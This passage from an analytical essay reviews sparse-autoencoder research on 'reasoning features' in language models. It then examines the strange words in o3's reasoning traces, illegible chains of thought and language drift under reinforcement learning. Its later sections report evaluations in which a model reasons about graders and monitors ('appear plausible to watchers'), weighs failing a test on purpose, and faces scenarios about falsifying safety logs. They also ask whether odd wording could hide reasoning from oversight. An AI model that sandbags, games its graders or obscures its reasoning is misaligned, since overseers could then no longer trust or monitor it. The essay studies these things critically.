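Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to examine up to 20 of the features that the insertion test had left unexplained in each configuration. They gave Gemini the texts that activated a feature most, and it proposed what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote text without reasoning that should activate the feature, which counted as a counterexample if activation reached half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. It also paraphrased reasoning that had activated the feature, and a paraphrase counted as a counterexample if activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and could stop after three successes of each kind.

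None of the 248 features examined in the main configurations was classified as a genuine reasoning feature. One feature in Gemma-3-4B clearly detects the phrase "First, I need to". It was strongly active on a text about unlocking a front door, but not on a paraphrased calculation that began "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally."

Other counterexamples are less convincing. In one supposedly non-reasoning text, the writer is assembling a bookshelf and decides to look for pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom, which is practical reasoning. Some paraphrases also remove the reasoning. In one original, the writer plans how to discuss the ethics of AI, but the paraphrase only states where the ethical risks are greatest. A feature that tracked planning should respond to the bookshelf text and not to that paraphrase.

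The stopping rule also makes it hard for an imperfect feature to pass. If a feature responds wrongly to 10% of Gemini's attempts, the chance of at least three errors in 50 attempts is 89%. But most features failed much sooner, with three quarters of the searches ending within two rounds. At a 10% error rate, the chance of three errors of each kind in ten attempts is about 0.5%. The features must therefore have failed often on these texts, although Gemini was writing them specifically to make the features fail.

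### Two steering experiments

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with its three top-ranked features. The abstract describes the changes in accuracy as minimal, but some were large:

| Benchmark | No steering | Feature 1053 | Feature 0 | Feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

Guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would give 25% accuracy, so the first two features probably disrupted the model's output. If so, their results are weak evidence of what those features represent.

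Galichin and colleagues got better results in the DeepSeek model. They tried all 46 features on MATH-500. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4. They then tested the nine best, plus one that shortened traces, on three benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30. Choosing the best nine of 46 on MATH-500 favours features that scored well there by chance, so their later gains on the same benchmark may be too high. The 2.2-point gain and the 20.5% longer traces that the abstract reports together come from different features. The feature with the 2.2-point gain lengthened traces by only about 5%.

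Even a reliable gain from steering wouldn't settle what a feature represents. Ma and colleagues point out that steering a feature for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often, and the model might then recheck because the word is in its text. Steering would then change the reasoning even though the feature represented only a word. One could test this by banning "wait" and similar words from the output while steering. If the model still rechecked more often, the feature would have to do more than promote those words.

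### Why a sparsity penalty can favour a cue

Ma and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why an autoencoder might keep the word and lose the reasoning. They assume that the activity on reasoning text has two parts:

x = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as "wait", and a is its strength. The random part, g, is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, and b sets its overall size.

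Suppose the autoencoder already has one feature for each direction and only has to choose the strengths. For a direction with true value x, it picks the strength z that minimises

(x − z)² + λ|z|

The solution is to move x towards zero by λ/2, and to set it to zero if it is smaller than that. With λ = 0.4, every value shrinks by 0.2. The table shows what happens to a signal whose squared values add up to 1, depending on how many directions share it equally:

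| Directions | Value in each | Strength after the penalty | Share of the squared size kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 36% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |

The cue occupies one direction and mostly survives, while an equally large signal in 100 directions disappears. With random values, a few exceed the threshold by chance. The theorem limits how much of the varying part survives on average:

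expected squared size kept ≤ b² × √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

For b = 1, λ = 0.4 and 100 directions, u is 2 and at most 5.4% survives. With 400 directions, u is 4 and less than 0.01% survives.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model takes the features as given and orthogonal, and leaves out how an autoencoder learns them. Real autoencoders can have many more features than the activations have dimensions, and could learn a single feature for a combination of directions that recurs often. In the theorem, no combination recurs because the varying part is pure random noise.

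The mathematics is also the same for words and for reasoning. If rechecking had a stable direction of its own, the same calculation would predict that the autoencoder keeps it. The theorem assumes that the cue is stable and the reasoning is spread out, and whether a real network meets these conditions has to be tested empirically. Ma and colleagues describe the analysis as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of training.

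### Cues, processes and larger units of text

A feature can respond to a word and still represent more than the word. Inserting three French words into an English text would probably make a feature for French more active, but it would still be a feature for French. Similarly, a feature for rechecking might respond to a stray "wait" because the word so often accompanies rechecking. The insertion test alone therefore can't show that a feature detects only words. Paraphrases are a better test, since a feature for rechecking should stay active when the rechecking is expressed without "wait".

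Galichin and colleagues found evidence that is hard to explain by words alone. They trained an autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, the base version of the DeepSeek model, and then trained it further on the base model's activity on reasoning traces. Only 4% of the 46 features appeared. After a final stage of training on the reasoning model's activity on such traces, 51–60% appeared. Both models processed the same kind of text, so the features depend on the model as well as on the words. But a feature counted as present only if its direction closely matched the original. Fine-tuning could have changed the direction that represents "wait", which would have made a detector for the word look new.

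Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. They don't rule out features that mix a cue with part of the reasoning, or reasoning that many features represent together. Neither would meet their criteria, which require a single feature that doesn't depend on wording.

Single tokens may also be too small a unit. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) describes an autoencoder that learns features for whole reasoning steps. A simple classifier using these features predicts whether a step is correct and logical at least 10% more accurately than always choosing the more common answer. These predictions can still rely on wording, since markers such as "Therefore" also correlate with right answers.

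Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested whether units larger than a token help. Their autoencoder describes the average activity over 32 to 512 tokens. They had a language model write passages that contain backtracking, such as a change of plan after an obstacle, and then rewrite 100 of them without "wait" and similar cues. The new autoencoder's best feature for backtracking detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the best features from two token-level autoencoders detected under 5%. Each detector's threshold let it respond to at most 5% of unrelated texts, so the token-level features did no better than chance.

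This result supports the criticism of token-level features and suggests that the problem can be avoided. But the comparison is biased towards the new method, because the rewriting removed words that had activated the two token-level features, but not necessarily words that the new feature relied on. The passages are also short narratives written by another model, so the test doesn't show that the new feature responds when a reasoning model rechecks its own work.

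### Activity just before "wait"

An obvious way to avoid detecting the word is to look at the network before the word appears. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes two models at once. Each feature has one strength but two patterns, one for each model:

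base model's activity ≈ Σ fⱼ·vⱼ(base)

reasoning model's activity ≈ Σ fⱼ·vⱼ(reasoning)

If a feature's pattern is large in the reasoning model and close to zero in the base model, fine-tuning probably created the feature. If the pattern is large in both models, they share the feature.

The crosscoder had 32,768 features. To find those that affect "wait", Troitskii and colleagues cut traces just before the word and asked how much its probability would change if they set a feature to zero. Doing this separately for every feature would take more than 32,000 runs per trace, so they used an approximation:

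contribution of feature j ≈ fⱼ × (vⱼ · gradient)

The gradient describes how the probability of "wait" responds to a small change in each number of the activity. If a feature has strength 2 and each unit raises the probability by 3 percentage points, the feature contributes about 6 points. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to calculate the contributions of all features. Troitskii and colleagues averaged these contributions over 620 traces and kept the 50 features that raised the probability of "wait" most and the 50 that lowered it most.

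The features that made the model more likely to write "wait" activated most strongly on the words "wait" and "But". Steering with these features often produced "WaitWait", and steering in the opposite direction removed the word. Troitskii and colleagues conclude that the features may simply contribute to producing the word, and that it is unclear whether they can trigger a particular kind of reasoning.

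The features that made "wait" less likely looked more varied. One was active on full stops at the end of the reasoning and another on final answers. This group also contained more features that only the reasoning model had. When Troitskii and colleagues steered with some of them, the model returned to its initial approach, expressed uncertainty or recalled unrelated facts.

Those examples are weak evidence about reasoning. All of them continue the same trace, about finding three primes that add up to 100. The passage meant to express uncertainty keeps repeating "I don't know", and the one meant to recall knowledge drifts to a study about the US government. At the strongest setting, the added pattern is 1.5 times as large as the activity it changes, which could easily disrupt the text. Some continuations begin with "Wait", although the feature should have made that word less likely.

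A larger test used 100 MATH-500 problems, 81 of which the model had solved without steering. Troitskii and colleagues steered the first 100 tokens with one feature at a time:

| Feature | Effect on "wait" | Accuracy | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | Lowers | 84% | +28% |
| 744 | Lowers | 81% | +39% |
| 25929 | Lowers | 79% | +21% |
| 31748 | Raises | 61% | +45% |

The first three accuracies are within chance variation of 81%, while the last is clearly lower. All four features lengthened the responses, whether they made "wait" more or less common. Strong steering in any direction might do the same, and steering with random patterns of equal size would test that.

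A feature measured before "wait" can't be responding to that occurrence of the word, because the model hasn't written it yet. But the method selects features by their effect on the probability of "wait", so it will find features that promote the word whether or not they have anything to do with rechecking.

The criteria of Ma and colleagues suggest how to distinguish a feature for rechecking from a feature for the word "wait". Researchers could collect places where the model is about to recheck but starts with other words, such as "Let me verify", and places where it writes "wait" without rechecking anything. For a fair comparison, the token just before these words should be the same in both groups, for example a full stop followed by a blank line. A feature for rechecking would be active in the first group and mostly inactive in the second, while a feature for the word would show the reverse.

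## Strange words in the traces of OpenAI's o3

The reasoning model o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, wrote words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "marinade" in places where they make no obvious sense, sometimes many times in a row. Some readers think they are filler, others a private vocabulary, and others an accident of training. OpenAI doesn't show users o3's full traces, so almost all the evidence comes from excerpts and counts that OpenAI and its partners chose to publish.

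### The published traces

Most of the excerpts come from a 2025 paper on scheming by Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reprints several of them. In one, o3 writes about how others might check its work, then produces "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In another, it repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" ten or more times, writes "Ok I'm going insane", and returns to the task in fairly normal English.

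Other unusual words are easier to follow. In o3's stated aim to "appear plausible to watchers", "watchers" seems to mean whoever might be checking its output. In another trace, a developer's rule "overshadows" a user's instruction, where most writers would write "overrides".

### How common the words are

Schoen and colleagues divided each word's frequency in the traces by its frequency in a 2017 sample of web text. "Overshadow" was up to about 60,000 times as common in the traces as in the web text. "Marinade" was 8,344 times as common in traces from science questions and 6,943 times as common in traces from tests of alignment. Capabilities training is the reinforcement learning meant to make the model better at difficult tasks. The unusual words were rare at the start of this training and became much more common during it.

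Ratios like these favour rare words, as pointwise mutual information does. A word that makes up 1% of web text can't be more than 100 times as common anywhere else. The ratio also doesn't show how often a word appears in the traces. A ratio of 8,344 for "marinade" means about 8 uses per 1,000 words if the word occurs once per million words of web text, but about one use per 12,000 words if it occurs once per 100 million.

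An average rate also doesn't show how a word is distributed across traces. Suppose 100 traces of 5,000 tokens each contain "disclaim" 500 times in total. The rate is 1 per 1,000 tokens whether every trace contains the word five times, which would suggest a habit of vocabulary, or a single trace contains all 500 uses, which would suggest a rare breakdown.

One sceptic on the forum LessWrong guessed that the printed excerpts were one-in-a-thousand oddities, but withdrew the guess when others pointed out how often the words appear. Schoen added that the paper almost always pairs hand-picked excerpts with randomly selected ones. The words are clearly common in o3's traces, but the published figures come mainly from alignment tests and science questions, and don't show how many ordinary traces contain long runs of them.

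### Words for graders and monitors

OpenAI published further figures in March 2026, in a post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya about "metagaming", their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario given to the model. They compared versions of o3 saved during capabilities training, before any safety training, on five test scenarios.

Early versions rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later versions used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to graders or monitors outside the scenario. The model also used "Redwood", apparently from the safety organisation Redwood Research, for various things related to deception, testing or alignment. It wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", up to about 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens in one scenario.

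In a scenario about falsifying safety logs, the share of traces with metagaming rose steadily while their length stayed about the same. Longer traces therefore don't explain the trend, though they may explain part of the rise in DeepSeek's reflective words.

A word can refer to something new without changing its meaning. "Watchers" is ordinary English for people who watch. If the model starts to reason more about graders, it will use "watchers" for them more often, even though the word still means the same thing. "Redwood" is better evidence of a new meaning, because the name of one organisation has come to refer to a whole subject. The four words are also a selected sample, since the team found such terms through extensive manual review.

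### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for the stranger words predict different patterns in the text:

| Explanation | Where the words should appear | Effect of replacing them in a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Filler or separator | Between attempts or in long runs, on any topic | Little, if another filler takes their place |
| Private meaning | With particular topics, in positions that fit the grammar | Changes the reasoning that follows |
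| Residue of training | In fixed phrases, after reasoning that earned rewards | Little or none |

Filler could be useful even if it has no content. 1a3orn suggests that a model stuck on a failed approach might write nonsense to push that approach further back in its context, much as a person who is stuck takes a walk. If so, the words should come in large blocks, and deleting a block should make the model less likely to recover.

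1a3orn illustrates the residue explanation by comparing the model to an athlete who wins in red socks and keeps wearing them. Training can reinforce a stumble along with the good reasoning around it, as with "wait" in R1-Zero. A related experiment in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* suggests that training can leave such residue. Researchers trained models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, and several setups, especially those with a high temperature, produced accurate models that wrote nonsensical tokens.

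The words around "marinade" fit this explanation well. In the published traces from a sandbagging test, which checks whether a model deliberately underperforms, 100 of the 114 uses were in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". A word with its own meaning would normally appear in more varied contexts. The phrase as a whole could still have a function, just as "kith and kin" has a meaning even though "kith" rarely appears outside it.

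"Overshadow" is used more like an ordinary word, since it also appears as "overshadows" with a subject and an object. One reader of the traces argued that pure filler wouldn't have such variants. Another replied that the two forms share no tokens in OpenAI's vocabulary, so training could have turned one into filler without changing the other. The list may mix different kinds of words, so an explanation that works for "marinade" may not work for "overshadow" or "watchers".

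1a3orn also considers whether o3 is deliberately concealing its reasoning from human readers and finds this unlikely. If o3 used odd words to hide its reasoning, we would expect more of them on alignment tests, but "marinade" was about 20% more common on science questions. Another proposed test checks whether the words form a language by looking for the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, a pattern in word frequencies found in all human languages. This test is weaker because text typed at random, spaces included, follows a similar law.

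### Putting the words into a prompt

One o3 user tested the strange words by adding some of them to a request for a new kind of sudoku. The summary of o3's reasoning didn't mention them. When the user replaced them with other words, including "glitch", "quantum" and "syntax", o3 called the phrase a stylistic choice. The user tentatively concluded that the strange words work as padding, without meaning or grammar.

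The result is fragile. A second user repeated the version with "glitch" and found only a passing reference to "a more glitchy feel". That user also tried near-synonyms of the strange words, such as "renounce" for "disclaim", and o3 mentioned only one of them, inaccurately. "Glitch" suits a puzzle better than "disclaim" does, and the original prompt misspelled "disclaim" once. Both users saw only summaries of the traces, which could have left out a remark.

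Even a reliable result might not apply to traces. Prompts often contain stray text, such as scraps of web pages, and models learn to ignore it. In a trace, the words follow the model's own reasoning, and reinforcement learning could have given them an effect only there. A model can also use a token without commenting on it, as it does with full stops.

The blogger nostalgebraist tried to get around the difference by asking o3 to decipher a phrase made of eight of the words. The model treated it as a possible cipher, then began repeating the same words in its own trace without connecting them to the phrase. This shows that o3 couldn't explain the words, even while using them. Testing whether they affect its answers would require deleting or replacing them partway through a trace and resampling, which outsiders can't do with o3. They also can't use OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b instead,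 because Schoen and colleagues didn't find the vocabulary there.

### Illegible traces from other models

Some other companies' models also write illegible reasoning, which makes o3's strange words look less like a peculiarity of one model. Arun Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models on graduate-level science questions and had GPT-4o score how hard their traces were to read. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote illegible passages before giving a perfectly readable answer, while the Claude models' traces were notably more legible.

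Jose also cut QwQ's traces where they became illegible and made the model answer at once. Accuracy fell by 53%, which Jose took as evidence that the illegible text was useful. But the cut also removed any readable reasoning after that point, so Jose would have needed to cut readable traces at similar points for comparison. Across 100 attempts at each question, illegibility had almost no correlation with correctness (0.06). So writing illegibly didn't seem to make the model more accurate, though the illegible text could still have contributed to its answers.

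The results for R1 turned out to depend on the company that ran the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) repeated the experiment with Jose's code on a different host:

| DeepSeek-R1 | Jose's host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
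| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. On the questions with the least readable traces, 78% of the first host's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the second host's answers to the same questions. A faulty setup on the first host would explain both the nonsense and the lower accuracy. Jose found this convincing and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose still defends the finding that models make some use of illegible text, and points out that it could help a model even if readable reasoning would help more.

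R1's nonsense contained unrelated words and fragments from several languages, as if the software had drawn tokens almost at random, whereas o3 kept returning to the same few words. A hosting fault is a poor explanation for o3's small, stable vocabulary, and OpenAI ran o3 itself.

### Repetition and safety training

Schoen at first thought that capabilities training had caused all of o3's odd language, but changed this view after seeing traces from before safety training. Those traces already contained the strange words, though long runs such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far less common. OpenAI hasn't published counts of the runs before and after safety training, so the size of the difference is unclear.

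The suspected cause is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI's system card for o3 describes as a way to have models reason about safety policies before they respond. Its first stage fine-tunes the model on example traces, which directly changes how the model writes its own. The evidence on timing is good, but it doesn't separate the effect of that stage from the effect of the rest of safety training.

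The words may also serve as discourse markers in the earlier traces. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation and oversight*, the model is deciding whether to fail a test on purpose. It writes "But overshadow parted illusions:" where a person might write "But here's the catch:", and then gives a relevant objection to its previous argument. One of the researchers warns in the same discussion that turning such a trace into a single story is like reading tea leaves.

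Safety training changed how often metagaming appeared in traces, but the direction depended on the scenario. Between the end of capabilities training and release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of traces in the log-falsification scenario and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in one about sandbagging. The released model's traces are therefore poor evidence of what capabilities training did.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* suggests a further cause. It proposes that o3's language formed under adversarial pressure, as if OpenAI had penalised the model for what it wrote in its traces, and criticises the company for never explaining the language. A reply to the post objects that too little is known about o3's training to say. It also cites a comparison in which o3 was easier to monitor than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though Claude's traces were much clearer to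 read, so strange wording evidently does not always mean that reasoning is hidden.

Training can also put pressure on traces without the developer knowing it at the time. OpenAI later disclosed that it had graded some models' traces by mistake during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

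### Does meaning drift by default?

In an exchange on LessWrong in 2026, Schoen argued that meanings drift by default when training rewards only the outcome, unless the developer acts to prevent it. Schoen's evidence includes the new uses of "watchers" in o3, the mixed languages that DeepSeek reported in R1-Zero, and a coding model from Meta whose developers saw training reinforce some gibberish. Schoen did not claim that models invent whole new languages. On this view, the traces of other models may be readable because their developers applied pressure that they didn't disclose.

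Nostalgebraist and 1a3orn replied that o3 is an outlier. Many other models write fairly normal English, including some that are more capable than o3. Nostalgebraist considers R1-Zero much easier to read than o3, even though R1-Zero's training put little pressure on readability. They think how readable a model's traces become may depend on the text it imitates before reinforcement learning begins. They also count o3 and OpenAI's later models as a single piece of evidence, since the later models may have learned from o3's traces.

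Nostalgebraist's main objection was that no trace can count against the theory of drift if illegible traces support it and legible ones only show that the developer must have intervened. If undisclosed training makes the legible traces uninformative, neither side can use them. The problem is worse for Claude, because some of its published traces may be summaries.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tried to settle part of this with mathematics. They define drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from human language to the model's output, averaged over prompts, where each output consists of a trace z and an answer y:

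drift = average over prompts of Σ P(z, y) × log [P(z, y) / π(z, y)]

Here P is the probability of the output in human language and π is its probability under the model. They prove that fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples puts an upper limit on drift, but training that rewards only right answers does not. This shows that drift can happen, though they make clear that it doesn't have to.

They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach. This is less alarming than it sounds, because their definition of drift covers the answer as well as the trace. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the traces that people would. If the model answers correctly 99% of the time, whatever the trace, its drift is 0.21 bits. At 99.9% the drift is 0.53 bits, and it grows without bound as accuracy approaches 100%, although every trace is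 still ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model wrote an argument that people would read as wrong and then gave the right answer, this would mean that the argument's words had changed their meaning. That is possible, but the model could also have ignored the argument.

Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on grade-school mathematics, either by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on worked solutions. To measure how readable the traces were, they had other models guess each answer from part of the trace. For Llama and Gemma, which could hardly solve the problems before training, reinforcement learning gave less readable traces than fine-tuning. For Qwen, which could already solve them, the two methods gave almost equally readable traces. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes from learning new tasks, but they tested only three models, so some other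 difference between the model families could be responsible. The worked solutions were also written to be easy to follow, so part of the gap may come from fine-tuning making traces clearer.

For Llama and Gemma, models from separate reinforcement learning runs were worse at following each other's traces than models from separate fine-tuning runs were. This suggests that each reinforcement learning run changes a model's traces in a different way. If the same holds for large models, o3 and GPT-5 would be unlikely to develop the odd use of "illusions" independently. GPT-5's traces contain the word in similarly odd places, which supports the view that the two models are related and don't count as separate cases.

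The saved versions of o3 support Schoen's account of o3 itself, at least for "watchers" and "Redwood". They can't show what happens by default, because o3 is only one model and OpenAI has only partly described its training.

### What training checkpoints could settle

OpenAI could answer many of these questions with the versions of o3 it has already saved. It would give each version the same ordinary tasks at the same temperature and publish, for each word, the rate per 1,000 tokens, the share of traces that contain it and the length of its runs. If the rate rose during capabilities training and long runs appeared only after safety training, that would confirm Schoen's account of the timing. To test whether the example traces caused the runs, OpenAI could repeat safety training from the last version before it, once with those traces and once without them.

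Resampling at each stage would help separate the three explanations. Researchers would cut traces off at a strange word and have the model continue them with the word kept, replaced by another strange word, or replaced by a plain paraphrase. If another strange word changed the later reasoning but a paraphrase didn't, "overshadow" and "marinade" would have distinct functions. If a paraphrase changed the reasoning but another strange word didn't, the strange words would be interchangeable filler. If neither replacement changed it, they would probably be residue.

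Several developers would have to publish such series to show whether drift is the default, along with a record of every reward or set of examples that affected the text of the traces. The most useful runs would start from the same base model and differ only in whether training put pressure on the trace. Schoen would be right if meanings drifted in most of the runs without such pressure, but the evidence would favour nostalgebraist and 1a3orn if they drifted only from certain starting points.
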